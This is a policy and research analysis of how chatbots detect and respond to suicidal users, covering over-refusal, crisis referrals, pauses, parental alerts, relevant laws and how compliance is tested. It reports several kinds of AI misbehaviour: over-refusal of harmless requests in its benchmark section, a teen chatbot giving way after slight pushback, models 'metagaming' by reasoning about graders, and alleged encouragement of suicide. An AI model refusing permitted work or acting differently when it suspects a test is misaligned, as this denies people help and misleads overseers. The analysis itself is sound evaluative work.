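Here too, each further gain in sensitivity adds more false alarms per additional person found. Moving from 80% to 90% sensitivity adds 48 false alarms for each additional person found, and moving from 90% to 95% adds about 200.

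A second check can reduce false flags. Suppose that a slower model reviews everyone whom the detector flags at 90% sensitivity, keeps 95% of the correct flags and rejects 90% of the false ones. The system then correctly flags 1.54 million people and wrongly flags 1.2 million, so its precision rises from 12% to 56%. It also misses 81,000 people whom the detector had correctly flagged. The slower model reviews only about 1% of users, which makes it practical for a system like Ash's. These figures assume that the second model is equally good on hard cases, but it may not be if both models misunderstand the same kinds of language.

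The right threshold depends on what happens after a user is flagged, because 12 million unnecessary calls to parents or the police would do far more harm than 12 million unnecessary banners. The wording of the law also affects which threshold operators choose. A statute that punishes every missed case pushes them towards the bottom of the table, while a duty to take reasonable measures allows them to weigh the harm of false alarms. Errors remain under either approach, and requiring 99% sensitivity could mean wrongly flagging a tenth of all users.

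### Harmless questions that chatbots refuse

False alarms lead to over-refusal, in which the chatbot declines a legitimate request because it resembles a forbidden one. An early benchmark, XSTest, used 250 handwritten safe prompts and found that models often reacted to individual words. OR-Bench later expanded the approach to 80,000 harmless prompts that looked dangerous.

Current models mostly pass these older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets, including 5,914 from tests of over-refusal. It counted a response as a refusal only if two judge models from different families agreed, and it recorded blocks by companies' classifiers separately. The models' scores on the classic over-refusal tests left little room for improvement. Anthropic similarly reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused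 0.075% of benign requests related to suicide and self-harm.

That is progress, but models that do well on familiar tests may still refuse reasonable requests in other settings. The October 2026 study of small models in criminal law found that telling a model about the user's legal authority could make it refuse more often. A prosecutor preparing a sexual abuse case might therefore get less information if she explains her job.

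Refusals can also change without notice. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) detected a sudden rise in refusals on abortion by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Given one prompt on the subject 100 times, the model explicitly refused 88 times and avoided answering the other 12. It refused a prompt on anti-abortion movements 75 times out of 100. The researchers suggest that the second prompt was close to the moderation system's threshold, where small random differences could change the result. OpenAI had announced no relevant change in policy, so a user could not have known whether the company had forbidden the subject or the refusal was due to chance.

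A broad topic classifier can refuse much more, as happened on other subjects when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's safeguards sent about 8% of the tasks in one general benchmark to an older model, and that another tester recorded refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that the false alarms have since decreased. Operators may have good reasons to accept such errors for dangerous biology, but an equally broad filter on suicide would turn away bereaved families and people looking for help.

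A low rate of harmful answers can hide how rarely a chatbot answers safe questions directly. Without its separate classifier, Ash gave harmful answers to 0.4% of one set of prompts about suicide and self-harm, compared with 12% to 44% for three GPT-5 models. But it directly answered only 5% of factual questions that clinicians rated very low risk, while the GPT-5 models answered all of them directly. Stamatis and colleagues say that Ash adjusted its directness more appropriately to risk. Their results only partly support this, because Ash answered medium-risk questions directly more often (18%) than very low-risk ones. Its indirect answers were not necessarily refusals, since a mental health chatbot may have good reasons to ask why someone wants a statistic. But a student researching suicide prevention would still find them frustrating.

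Moving a threshold only exchanges missed cases for false alarms, but a better model can reduce both. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refuses fewer harmless ones. Not every new model improves on both. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

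Counting refusals also misses a milder form of the same problem. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) found that when models were asked about books that schools and libraries had restricted, they mostly added warnings and hedged their answers instead of refusing. A teenager who asks about a novel with a gay character may get an answer with a warning that suggests something is wrong with the book, and a benchmark that counts only refusals would record that answer as a success.

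## Choosing what the chatbot does when the subject comes up

When a detector flags a message about suicide, the operator has to choose a response. The chatbot can refuse to discuss the subject, give a crisis number, or keep talking supportively while withholding information about means of suicide. The operator can also pause the conversation, alert a parent, bring in a human or call emergency services. Most laws require one or two of these responses and leave the others to the operator. Research on suicide prevention, nearly all of which concerns contact between people, gives fairly clear guidance on whether to talk about suicide but much less on what to do after that.

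### Refusing to discuss it

An operator can set up a refusal with little engineering, either by having the model reply that it can't discuss suicide or by using a filter to replace the model's reply with that message. None of the main chatbot laws clearly requires this, but an operator that reads SB 243 as a topic ban would have to do it. A chatbot that never discusses suicide cannot encourage it, which matters to a company facing lawsuits like the Raines'. Some people also fear that talking about suicide could give someone the idea.

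Madelyn Gould and colleagues tested that fear in a randomised trial with 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. Some classes took a survey with questions about suicide, and others took it without them. Students asked about suicide were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts afterwards, according to *Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents*, which summarises the trial. Among students with depression, substance use or a previous suicide attempt, those asked about suicide showed less distress (p = 0.01) and less suicidal behaviour (p = 0.02) than similar students who were not asked. Differences at least this large would arise by chance in only one or two of every hundred trials if the questions had no effect.

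Later findings are similar. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* cites meta-analyses in which asking people about suicide did not appear to induce it. The review *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* concludes that discussing suicide with patients often reduces their distress and suicidal thoughts. Yet the review also describes a 2015 survey in which 65% of ethics committee members worried that suicide research might increase participants' risk.

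These findings support letting a chatbot ask a user directly whether she is thinking about suicide, though this applies them to a setting the trial did not study. The students answered a fixed set of questions, whereas a companion chatbot may return to the subject every night for months and improvise each reply, which the trial cannot show is safe.

Refusal also looks worse given why people bring the subject to a chatbot. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws on written accounts from 53 American adults who had used AI during a mental health crisis, and on interviews with 16 mental health experts. Many respondents had turned to a chatbot because they could not reach a professional or were afraid of burdening other people. The paper treats messaging the chatbot as a form of help-seeking. If this is right, a refusal turns away someone who has just started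 to look for help. The sample of respondents is small, came through a mental health charity's website and newsletter, and includes nobody under 18, so it cannot show how common these experiences are or how teenagers would react.

### Talking without giving means

A chatbot can instead acknowledge the user's distress, ask whether she is safe, decline to give information about methods and encourage her to contact someone. Article 13 of China's measures requires roughly this when a user is in extreme distress. The amended text of a New York State Senate bill on chatbots for minors addresses information about methods more clearly, barring outputs that promote or "facilitate" suicide. "Facilitate" covers plain instructions, which the self-harm clause of Adam's Law may not cover.

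Studies of media coverage provide the closest evidence on what such a reply should contain. A 2020 meta-analysis in the *BMJ* by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicides rose by about 13% in the weeks after news reports of a celebrity's suicide. When the reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30%. An earlier Austrian study of 497 newspaper reports, led by the same researcher, found that stories about people who had considered suicide but not attempted it were associated with lower suicide rates afterwards. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* whom three boys talk out of killing himself.

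These studies were observational, so other events may explain part of the changes. They also concern stories that reached whole populations, while a chatbot writes for one person and adapts to that person's answers. The 13% and 30% figures are therefore not estimates of the effect of a chatbot's reply. Still, we can reasonably infer that a chatbot should withhold methods, avoid romanticizing death and describe how people have survived a crisis.

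There is less evidence on how to conduct the conversation itself, even for professionals. *Effective communication in eliciting and responding to suicidal thoughts* (McCabe, Garside and colleagues, 2016) found considerable evidence on what to assess, but little on how to ask or how to respond in ways that reduce distress. Under a law that requires "supportive" replies, operators would therefore have to do something that clinicians had not worked out well a decade ago.

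The main danger of supportive conversation is that the user may come to rely on the chatbot instead of people. Adam's Law has a clause on reliance that addresses this for children. Ajmani and colleagues propose a sensible test that applies to adults too. The conversation should leave the user more ready to take a positive step, such as contacting someone, and less ready to act on any harmful intention.

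### What a crisis number can do

Most chatbot laws require a crisis referral. New York's law, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, requires a protocol with reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and a notice that refers the user to a service such as 988, the national crisis line. SB 243 requires a similar notice, and Adam's Law adds that, for children, the support must be "timely" and the referral "clear". Referrals take little effort, connect the user with people trained to help, and do little harm when they are unnecessary.

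Many people who are shown a crisis line's number don't call it. Ajmani and colleagues cite research in which crisis lines reduced immediate risk for callers, but few people used them after seeing a number without any context. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* cites similar findings for online searches. It adds that programmes encouraging people to seek help have improved their attitudes but not, on average, their behaviour, and that those whose symptoms are worst are often the most reluctant to look for it. A regulator therefore cannot use evidence that crisis lines help callers to estimate how many people a chatbot's hotline notice will help.

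The same study examined what happens when a user turns down the referral. In September 2026 the researchers ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. Each simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused outside help up to ten times and then changed the subject. Nearly every chatbot gave a referral in its first reply, but their responses to the refusals varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten.

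Neither approach is obviously right. The chatbots that stopped urging outside help sooner more often presented themselves as the user's source of support. Claude Opus 5 told one simulated user, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." That is kind, but saying it to a child might count as encouraging reliance under Adam's Law. However, the Claude models asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after the user refused help, while the most persistent chatbot mostly repeated its referral. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the user from getting it.

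That question is standard in gatekeeper training, which teaches ordinary people to ask about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and connect them with it. The answer may change which referral makes sense. Someone who can't speak aloud at home may be willing to text a crisis line, and someone who fears the police may want to know what a counsellor would do with their name. The researchers suggest adapting this training to chatbots but acknowledge that nobody yet knows which kind of persistence works. Their users followed a script, and the models ran without the extra instructions that consumer apps may add, so real conversations could go differently. Still, if a law required only a first referral, all 17 chatbots would have met it almost equally well.

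### Pausing the conversation

Some lawmakers think the chatbot should stop talking. California's AB 1988, by Assemblymember Gail Pellerin, originally required a 20-minute pause if a user repeated or escalated a stated intent to harm herself or others. The amended text in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) makes the pause open-ended. After the first credible statement, the chatbot must acknowledge the user's distress, refer her to 988 and warn her that a second such statement within 72 hours will stop the conversation. After the second, it may display only supportive messages and crisis contacts until a human moderator reviews the exchange. The moderator then follows the operator's published policy, which may involve ending the pause, suspending the account or notifying someone.

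The best argument for a pause is that the chatbot sometimes makes matters worse. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) cites a lawsuit over the death of a 23-year-old Texan in July 2025, which alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him during a four-hour conversation. If this is true, cutting the conversation off might have given him a chance to reconsider, whereas a hotline notice would have let it continue. The bill's sponsor, Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, argued that timely human intervention can reduce the risk of harm within minutes. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) recommended supporting the bill.

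The sponsor argues for human contact, but the bill guarantees only that the chatbot will stop replying. The bill cites research on crisis counselling for its finding that pauses can interrupt rumination and reduce impulsivity. In counselling, a person is present during the pause, whereas a user whose chatbot stops replying may be alone and has to call for help herself. The bill sets no deadline for the moderator's review, and its definition of a moderator does not require clinical training.

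Another problem is that the warning tells a user who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts that the conversation will be paused if she mentions them again. AB 1988 forbids operators from describing the pause as a punishment, but many users would probably see it as one and learn to hide what they feel, so the detector would find fewer people at risk.

Pellerin had three Senate committee hearings on the bill cancelled in June 2026, and it appears to have stalled.

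New York's S 5668 would go much further. If the operator of a companion chatbot determines that a user is expressing thoughts of self-harm, it would have to lock her out for at least 24 hours and display a crisis contact. For minors, the lockout would last at least three days. No human would have to review the decision, and the bill does not distinguish a passing wish to be dead from a plan for suicide. An operator that knows an adult user has such thoughts but fails to lock her out or show the contact could be liable if she later harms herself.

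A long shutdown might help someone whose relationship with a character has become part of the danger. For everyone else, it removes a source of comfort at a bad moment, and children lose it for the longest time. It would also make detection errors much more harmful. With the detector in the earlier example, about 12 million people a week would lose access by mistake. The free-speech group FIRE objects to such lockouts on constitutional grounds in *Same old playbook, new target*. The bill's last recorded step was its referral to the Senate Rules Committee on 13 June 2025, according to Plural Policy's *S 5668* (2025).

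A narrower pause would keep most of the benefit. The operator could end the role-play and block the character from returning, but keep a plain, supportive assistant available. The character could then no longer approve a user's plan, and the user would still get replies.

### Telling a parent

Adam's Law requires more than a referral if the operator "determines there is a credible and imminent threat" that a child will engage in suicide or self-harm. Under the text that GovBuddy reproduces, the operator must then do at least one of two things:

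- If the child's account is connected to a parent's, notify the parent as soon as practicable, provided that this does not risk serious harm to the child, and tell the child that it is doing so.
- Give the child a way to connect directly with 988 or an equivalent helpline, for instance through her own device.

An operator can therefore comply without ever telling a parent. The act also requires operators to tell children with linked accounts in advance that a parent may receive an alert.

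The case for telling parents is strong in most families. A parent can sit with the child, remove dangerous items from the house and take her to a doctor, none of which a chatbot can do. But a teenager who knows about the alerts may stop confiding in the chatbot, or move to one without them. Keeping the alerts secret would make this less likely, but it would be worse overall, because a child who discovered one might not trust the next adult who offered to help. None of the studies above measured whether a chatbot's message to a parent prevents self-harm.

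The trigger is also hard to apply. The act doesn't define "credible" or "imminent", and the duty begins only when the operator "determines" that a threat exists, so a company that assesses users carelessly will incur the duty less often. Even trained staff often misjudge the risk. McCabe and colleagues cite a British inquiry which found that most people who died by suicide had been rated low risk at their last contact with mental health services. An alert limited to imminent threats will probably miss many children in danger.

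Several federal proposals set a lower threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *CHAT Act* would require operators to immediately tell the parental account holder about "any interaction involving suicidal ideation". A bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would require a notification system for minors who express suicidal ideation. The SAFE KIDS Act would combine crisis resources with notice to parents of children at risk, according to Deseret News (2026). These bills would cover some children whom Adam's Law misses, but the House wording is so broad that operators might have to alert a student's parents when she asks about suicide in *Hamlet*. The House clause also makes no exception for cases where a parent is the reason the child wants to die.

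### Bringing in a person

China's regulators first proposed, in a December 2025 draft, that a human operator must take over the conversation if the user expressed an intention of suicide or self-harm. Mayer Brown (2026) describes the draft's tiered response, which also included preset supportive replies for serious risks. The draft's Chinese text also required the provider to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

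A trained person can notice hesitation, ask follow-up questions and take responsibility for a decision. But Jeremy Daum, a legal scholar, objected that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user believed was private could make matters worse (Singer and Sheehan, 2026, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*). This is plausible, particularly for someone who chose a chatbot to avoid other people's judgement, but no experiment supports it yet. How far it applies probably depends on how the person arrives. Offering a counsellor, whom the user can accept or decline, would be less alarming than having a stranger take over while the user is confiding in the chatbot.

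Cost is the other difficulty. The two-stage detector in the earlier example flagged about 2.7 million people a week. If a counsellor spent half an hour with each, the operator would need roughly 34,000 full-time staff for the conversations alone. A stricter trigger would reduce the staff needed but miss more people.

The final measures no longer require a human to take over, though providers may still bring one in. In City-Yuwa's translation, a provider that finds a user clearly in a life-threatening situation must intervene with measures such as appropriate assistance, and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. Latham & Watkins summarise the duty in the same way. Providers must also now ask all users for a guardian or emergency contact, whereas the draft described by Singer and Sheehan required this only for minors and older people.

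Calling emergency services is the most forceful response, and it may be the only one fast enough to save a user who says he is about to kill himself. Neither Adam's Law nor China's Article 13 expressly requires it, though AB 1988 would have let an operator include notifying the authorities in its policy. The committee's analysis describes a lawsuit over a 26-year-old man in Florida who allegedly told ChatGPT that his preparations were complete. Nobody alerted the authorities, and he died.

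An operator trying to send help may have only the user's email address, and a chatbot cannot see the user or hear his voice to check what he means. A police visit could frighten or humiliate someone who was quoting a song, and people who expect one may not disclose anything. An operator should probably call emergency services only when a user states an intention to act very soon, have a trained person check the conversation quickly, and explain the policy before a crisis happens.

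### A 15-year-old who is not safe at home

Suppose a 15-year-old has linked her chatbot account to her father's. She tells the chatbot that he hits her and that she has been thinking about killing herself. The rules and proposals would lead to very different responses, assuming each covered her chatbot.

| Rule | What happens to her |
|---|---|
| New York's companion law, in force | She gets a crisis referral, and the conversation can continue |
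| Adam's Law, from July 2027 | She gets a crisis referral. If the threat is credible and imminent, the operator must also offer a direct helpline connection or notify a parent, if that is safe |
| AB 1988, stalled | If the chatbot treats her words as intent or desire to harm herself, it warns her. A second such statement within 72 hours stops the conversation until a moderator reviews it |
| S 5668, proposed | She loses access for at least three days and sees a crisis contact |
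| CHAT Act, proposed | The holder of the parental account, her father, receives an immediate message |
| China's final measures, in force | She gets calming replies. If her life is clearly in danger, the provider must help her and contact her guardian or emergency contact |

The CHAT Act's response is the most dangerous because it would alert the man who hits her that she has been talking about her state of mind. China's rule could have the same effect if the provider contacts him as her guardian. S 5668 avoids that risk but ends what may be the only conversation she can safely have at home.

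Adam's Law works best in her case, provided the operator connects two facts. She has mentioned thoughts of suicide but no plan, so the chatbot should ask whether she intends to act and whether she is in danger now. If the threat is not imminent, the act doesn't require the operator to notify a parent. If the threat is imminent, the exception for serious harm should rule out alerting her father, and the operator must give her direct access to a helpline instead.

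The operator could easily miss that connection. She may have described the violence three weeks ago and mentioned suicide tonight, and an automatic alert based only on tonight's message would go to her father. Because the act's limit on memory exempts safety information, an operator can and should check for earlier reports of abuse before sending any alert. This includes alerts it sends voluntarily for less urgent risks, since the act's exception applies only to the notice for imminent threats.

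The chatbot can use the act's exception for information about abuse. It could tell the girl that she deserves to be safe, offer a crisis line she can text without being overheard, and ask whether she trusts a teacher, a doctor or a relative outside the house. If she refuses the crisis line, it should ask why before suggesting something else. Meanwhile, a trained reviewer should look at the conversation. If the girl is about to act or her father is threatening her, the operator should help her reach emergency services, or call them itself if it can locate her. This plan borrows from gatekeeper training and the school trial, neither of which tested a chatbot talking to an abused child.

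A later section of Adam's Law could undo some of this protection. If the operator learns that she has seriously harmed herself because of her conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent "if practicable", unless it has already done so. That section does not include the exception for serious harm. The operator could perhaps contact her mother, since the text requires notice only to "a parent", but that may not help if her parents live together.

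The operator must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, and the section preserves parents' rights to request a child's personal information. Her father might therefore try to obtain the messages in which she described what he did. The legislature could close both gaps by repeating the exception for serious harm in the later section and applying it to requests for records.

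## Testing whether a chatbot complies

The plan for the abused 15-year-old helps her only if the chatbot follows it. To find out whether it does, someone has to hold conversations like hers with the chatbot and judge the replies, because the operator's protocol doesn't show how the chatbot actually behaves. Two careful testers can do this with the same product and reach opposite conclusions, because every choice they make in designing a test leaves some of the chatbot's behavior unseen.

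### Building a test

A tester first needs a written standard for failure. Graders cannot apply "encourages self-harm" consistently, so the tester breaks it into narrower questions, such as whether the reply approved of the user's plan or named a crisis service. This makes the scores more consistent, but they leave out whatever the questions don't cover. For example, a reply may name a hotline but be so cold that the user stops talking. Testers also can't tell from replies alone whether an operator took "reasonable measures", because that depends on what the operator did beforehand.

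The tester then decides who plays the user. A fixed list of written prompts gives every chatbot the same questions, which makes comparisons fair, but the prompts don't change in response to what the chatbot writes. Once the prompts are public, a developer may also train a model on them, even by accident, and raise its score without making other conversations safer. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* (2026), a published report on the model and its safety tests, describes tests in which simulated users adapt to each reply. This can expose problems that develop over a long exchange, though a model simulating a 14-year-old may not write much like a real one. Human testers with real accounts are slow, but they can check things outside the conversation, such as whether a parent receives an alert.

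Tests that stop after one reply are easy to run but can be badly misleading. *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a Business Insider reporter posing as a 15-year-old asked ChatGPT for Teens to write an essay on *The Crucible*. It refused at first, which a one-reply test would have recorded as a success, but after slight pushback it produced a 608-word "model essay".

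A chatbot's replies to the same question vary at random, so a tester who asks it once may miss a bad answer that appears one time in 20. Asking it 100 times will almost certainly catch that answer, but doesn't test other wordings of the question.

Testers also have to grade the chatbot's replies. Clinicians are expensive, and those who worked with OpenAI often disagreed about which replies were desirable. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, language models grade each reply against the company's own policies. They can grade far more replies than people can, but a company's policies may differ from the law, and a grading model may make the same mistakes as the model it grades. A careful tester would have clinicians regrade a random sample, including replies that the grading model passed.

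OpenAI runs its main content tests on the model without the filters that surround it in ChatGPT, so the scores measure the model's own behaviour and probably understate the protection users have. Testing through the app comes closer to what a child would see, but an outside tester usually can't tell whether the model or the filters failed.

A model may also detect that it is being tested. In its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI describes "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. If a chatbot behaves better when a conversation looks like a test, its scores will overstate how well it complies in ordinary use.

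### The RAND study and its successors

In 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, published a test of how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answered questions about suicide. Thirteen clinical experts sorted 30 questions into five levels of risk. The researchers put each question to each chatbot 100 times, which gave 9,000 replies, and classified every reply as direct or indirect.

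ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did well at the extremes. ChatGPT and Claude directly answered the very low-risk questions every time, and none of the three directly answered a very high-risk one. They did not meaningfully distinguish the levels in between. Their odds of directly answering a high-risk question were not statistically different from their odds for a very low-risk one. Claude gave direct answers more often than ChatGPT, and Gemini much less often.

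Asking each question 100 times was a strength of the study, but the 3,000 replies from each chatbot still cover only 30 questions. The coding also doesn't measure quality, so a curt refusal and a thoughtful question about why the user wants to know can both be coded as indirect replies. Stamatis and colleagues' comparison of Ash with the GPT-5 models has the same problem, because a count of direct answers doesn't show whether Ash's replies were careful or unhelpful.

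In the September 2026 study of 17 chatbots, most differences appeared only after the user refused the first referral. Single questions are probably now too easy to separate better chatbots from worse ones, at least on referrals.

### ChatGPT for Teens, before and after

ChatGPT for Teens is a set of instructions, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI switches on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August 2026. After ChatGPT for Teens launched on 18 August, the institute ran the same prompts again on the same kinds of accounts, more than 4,000 in all. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

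Some protections worked, including refusing explicit sexual role-play. But ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals the institute thought necessary, and it scored below the institute's 95% threshold on three of five severe harms. Fowler (2026) reports a worse result in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, an account from inside the institute. Where clinical reviewers thought a crisis resource was necessary, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of replies before the launch and 23% afterwards. Referrals to a medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%, although ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult.

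A chatbot that names a hotline in 23% of such cases fails to name one in 77%, far more than one in four. Both figures can be right only if the institute's broader measure also counts other kinds of referral, such as advice to see a doctor. SB 243 requires a notice that refers suicidal users to a crisis service, so the hotline figure is closer to the legal requirement. But the institute's prompts covered several mental health conditions, and the law would not require a notice for every one.

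The institute calls its comparison a "natural experiment", meaning that an outside event created the two conditions, but ChatGPT's everyday model also changed. On 6 August, OpenAI began replacing GPT-5.5 Instant with two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Luna. At least some of the earlier tests therefore probably used the old model, and the switch may have caused the fall in referrals. Knowing the cause would help engineers find the fault, but missing hotline numbers affect teenagers either way.

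Sample size also matters. With 100 relevant prompts before the launch and 100 after, a fall from 33% to 23% could easily be due to chance. With 200 before and 200 after, the same fall would be hard to attribute to chance.

The most worrying result was that no parent received an alert when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, in some cases for an hour. The four alerts that arrived were all for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. OpenAI later disclosed that its systems can take several hours to activate on a newly linked account. This delay may explain the missing alerts in the shortest tests, but Fowler reports failures well beyond that period. The delay is also hard to excuse in a safety feature, since a parent may link the accounts the same evening she becomes worried.

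These failures don't by themselves show that OpenAI would break Adam's Law. The law lets an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat give the child direct access to a helpline instead of alerting a parent. The institute tested whether the product was safe and lived up to its advertising. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Futurism that parents would expect an alert if their child was in trouble (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

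Common Sense Media has campaigned for stricter chatbot laws, so it is not a neutral observer. The institute also takes money from industry, including companies whose products it assesses, though it says it keeps full editorial control. These interests could bias its findings in different directions. Others can easily check the most important findings with a few linked accounts.

### OpenAI's under-18 scores

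OpenAI first published separate scores for teenagers in the GPT-5.6 card of August 2026. Each score is the share of replies that met the company's standards for users under 18. The table below leaves out two of the six categories, gore and age-restricted goods and activities:

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
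| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |

OpenAI drew the examples from difficult real conversations, so a score of 0.984 does not mean that 1.6% of ordinary replies to teenagers are unacceptable. The scores are more useful for comparing models, but even that is uncertain. The company describes gains in two categories but says it observed no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 models. Sol's score for eating disorders rose by 17 percentage points, which could be statistically insignificant only if the test had about 50 independent examples or fewer. If the other tests were as small, most of the differences in the table could be due to chance.

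The results for GPT-6 are mixed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. But the smaller GPT-6 Luna reportedly scored only 0.904 on sexual content in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for an October update. Compared with the previous Luna's 0.984, the failure rate rose sixfold:

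(1 − 0.904) ÷ (1 − 0.984) = 0.096 ÷ 0.016 = 6.

The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, because even if OpenAI had used only 125 examples for each model, failures would have gone from 2 to 12. A change in the test might explain part of it, since OpenAI warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable because its policies, graders and examples change. ChatGPT's separate filters may also stop many of these replies before a teenager sees them. Still, the rise is large enough that a regulator would have good reason to ask OpenAI for a public explanation.

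### How many conversations are enough

Suppose that a tester runs 300 conversations and finds no failures. If each conversation has the same independent chance *p* of failing, the chance of 300 clean conversations is (1 − *p*)^300. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, the tester looks for the *p* that would make it happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01, or 1%.

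Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three, because for a large number of trials *n* the answer is close to 3 ÷ *n*.

| Conversations without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The same formula gives the number of trials needed to find a rare failure. If a chatbot encourages self-harm once in 10,000 conversations, a tester needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester who runs 300 conversations has a 3% chance.

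A test of that size is practical only with automatic grading. A clinician who spent ten minutes on each of 30,000 long conversations would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. But a grading model that wrongly flags 1% of acceptable conversations would produce about 300 false alarms alongside the three real failures, so people would have to review everything it flagged.

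The arithmetic is also valid only if the test conversations are a random sample of real ones, which they almost never are. A tester can find failures much faster by concentrating on role-play, long conversations and users who refuse help, but the resulting failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. A good programme would use one set of difficult conversations to find faults and another set resembling ordinary use to estimate how often they occur.

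Repeating the same prompts doesn't remove this limit. If all 30 of RAND's questions had produced perfect answers every time, up to about 9.5% of similar questions could still have produced bad answers, and that assumes the researchers had picked the 30 at random.

A chatbot that behaves well 95% of the time has a 38% chance of scoring below 95% on a test of 100 prompts. Anyone who sets a pass mark therefore needs to say how many trials the test requires and how much uncertainty it allows.

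### When the model changes

A test result applies to one version of the chatbot, and operators replace versions often. OpenAI published at least five system cards for new or updated models between 6 August and 17 November 2026, ending with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). One of them, the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), came 19 days after the October update. A product may also keep the same name when its model changes. OpenAI's 2025 addendum compares two versions of GPT-5 Instant, launched seven weeks apart.

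Training for one purpose can change behaviour elsewhere, because the same internal connections produce every reply. OpenAI's *GPT-Live*, a card for voice models, reports that the larger new model scored 0.96 on self-harm, up from 0.89 for the model it was compared with, but its score on emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82. A company that tested only for self-harm would have seen the improvement but missed the decline on emotional reliance.

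GPT-5.6 Sol is a more serious example. In long conversations with simulated users, it scored 0.901 on self-harm, compared with 0.967 for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. The share of unacceptable replies therefore tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%, while the model's score on teenagers' self-harm conversations in the table above rose slightly. The long-conversation score also rates replies individually, which makes whole conversations look safer than they are. If each reply failed independently, only about 35% of ten-reply conversations would contain no failure. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so the actual share would be higher.

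OpenAI acknowledged that the fall was statistically significant but released Sol anyway, because experiments with real users had not shown an increase in undesirable replies. The decision may have been reasonable, given that the simulated users were deliberately difficult, but it relied on company data that outsiders can't check.

An operator can change a chatbot's behaviour without replacing the model, by editing its standing instructions or moving a classifier's threshold. Testers should therefore record the date, version and account settings, and repeat the test after every significant change. They should also keep some prompts secret so that developers can't train on them.

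### What Adam's Law requires

From 1 July 2027, an operator that allows child users must carry out a risk assessment before it launches a new or substantially modified companion chatbot in California. A substantial modification is any update that "materially changes its functionality or performance". According to the text GovBuddy reproduces, the operator must summarise its tests for each kind of harm the act covers, including physical harm and severe psychological harm. It must describe its methods, cite the public benchmarks it consulted and name any child-safety experts who helped develop new ones. An operator that relies only on public benchmarks must explain why. It must also take and document measures that reasonably mitigate the risks it finds.

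The act sets no pass mark and no minimum number of conversations. An operator could run 300 short English prompts, find no problems and write a formally complete assessment. It doesn't have to publish the assessment or send it to the state, though it must publish a child safety policy that describes its protections in general terms.

An independent auditor later checks the operator's work. The first audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before the operator's first chatbot reaches the public if that is later, and further audits follow every two years. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, an exemption that probably covers many of the smaller companion apps. At OpenAI's recent pace, one audit cycle could cover more than 25 new or updated models.

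The operator also needs a new audit before releasing a substantial modification if its risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. The rule is sensible, but it has an obvious weakness: the operator conducts the assessment. With GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, a regulator could point to the tripled failure rate in long conversations, and the company could reply that its experiments with real users found no increase in harm. An operator whose tests were too small to detect a change would not trigger an audit.

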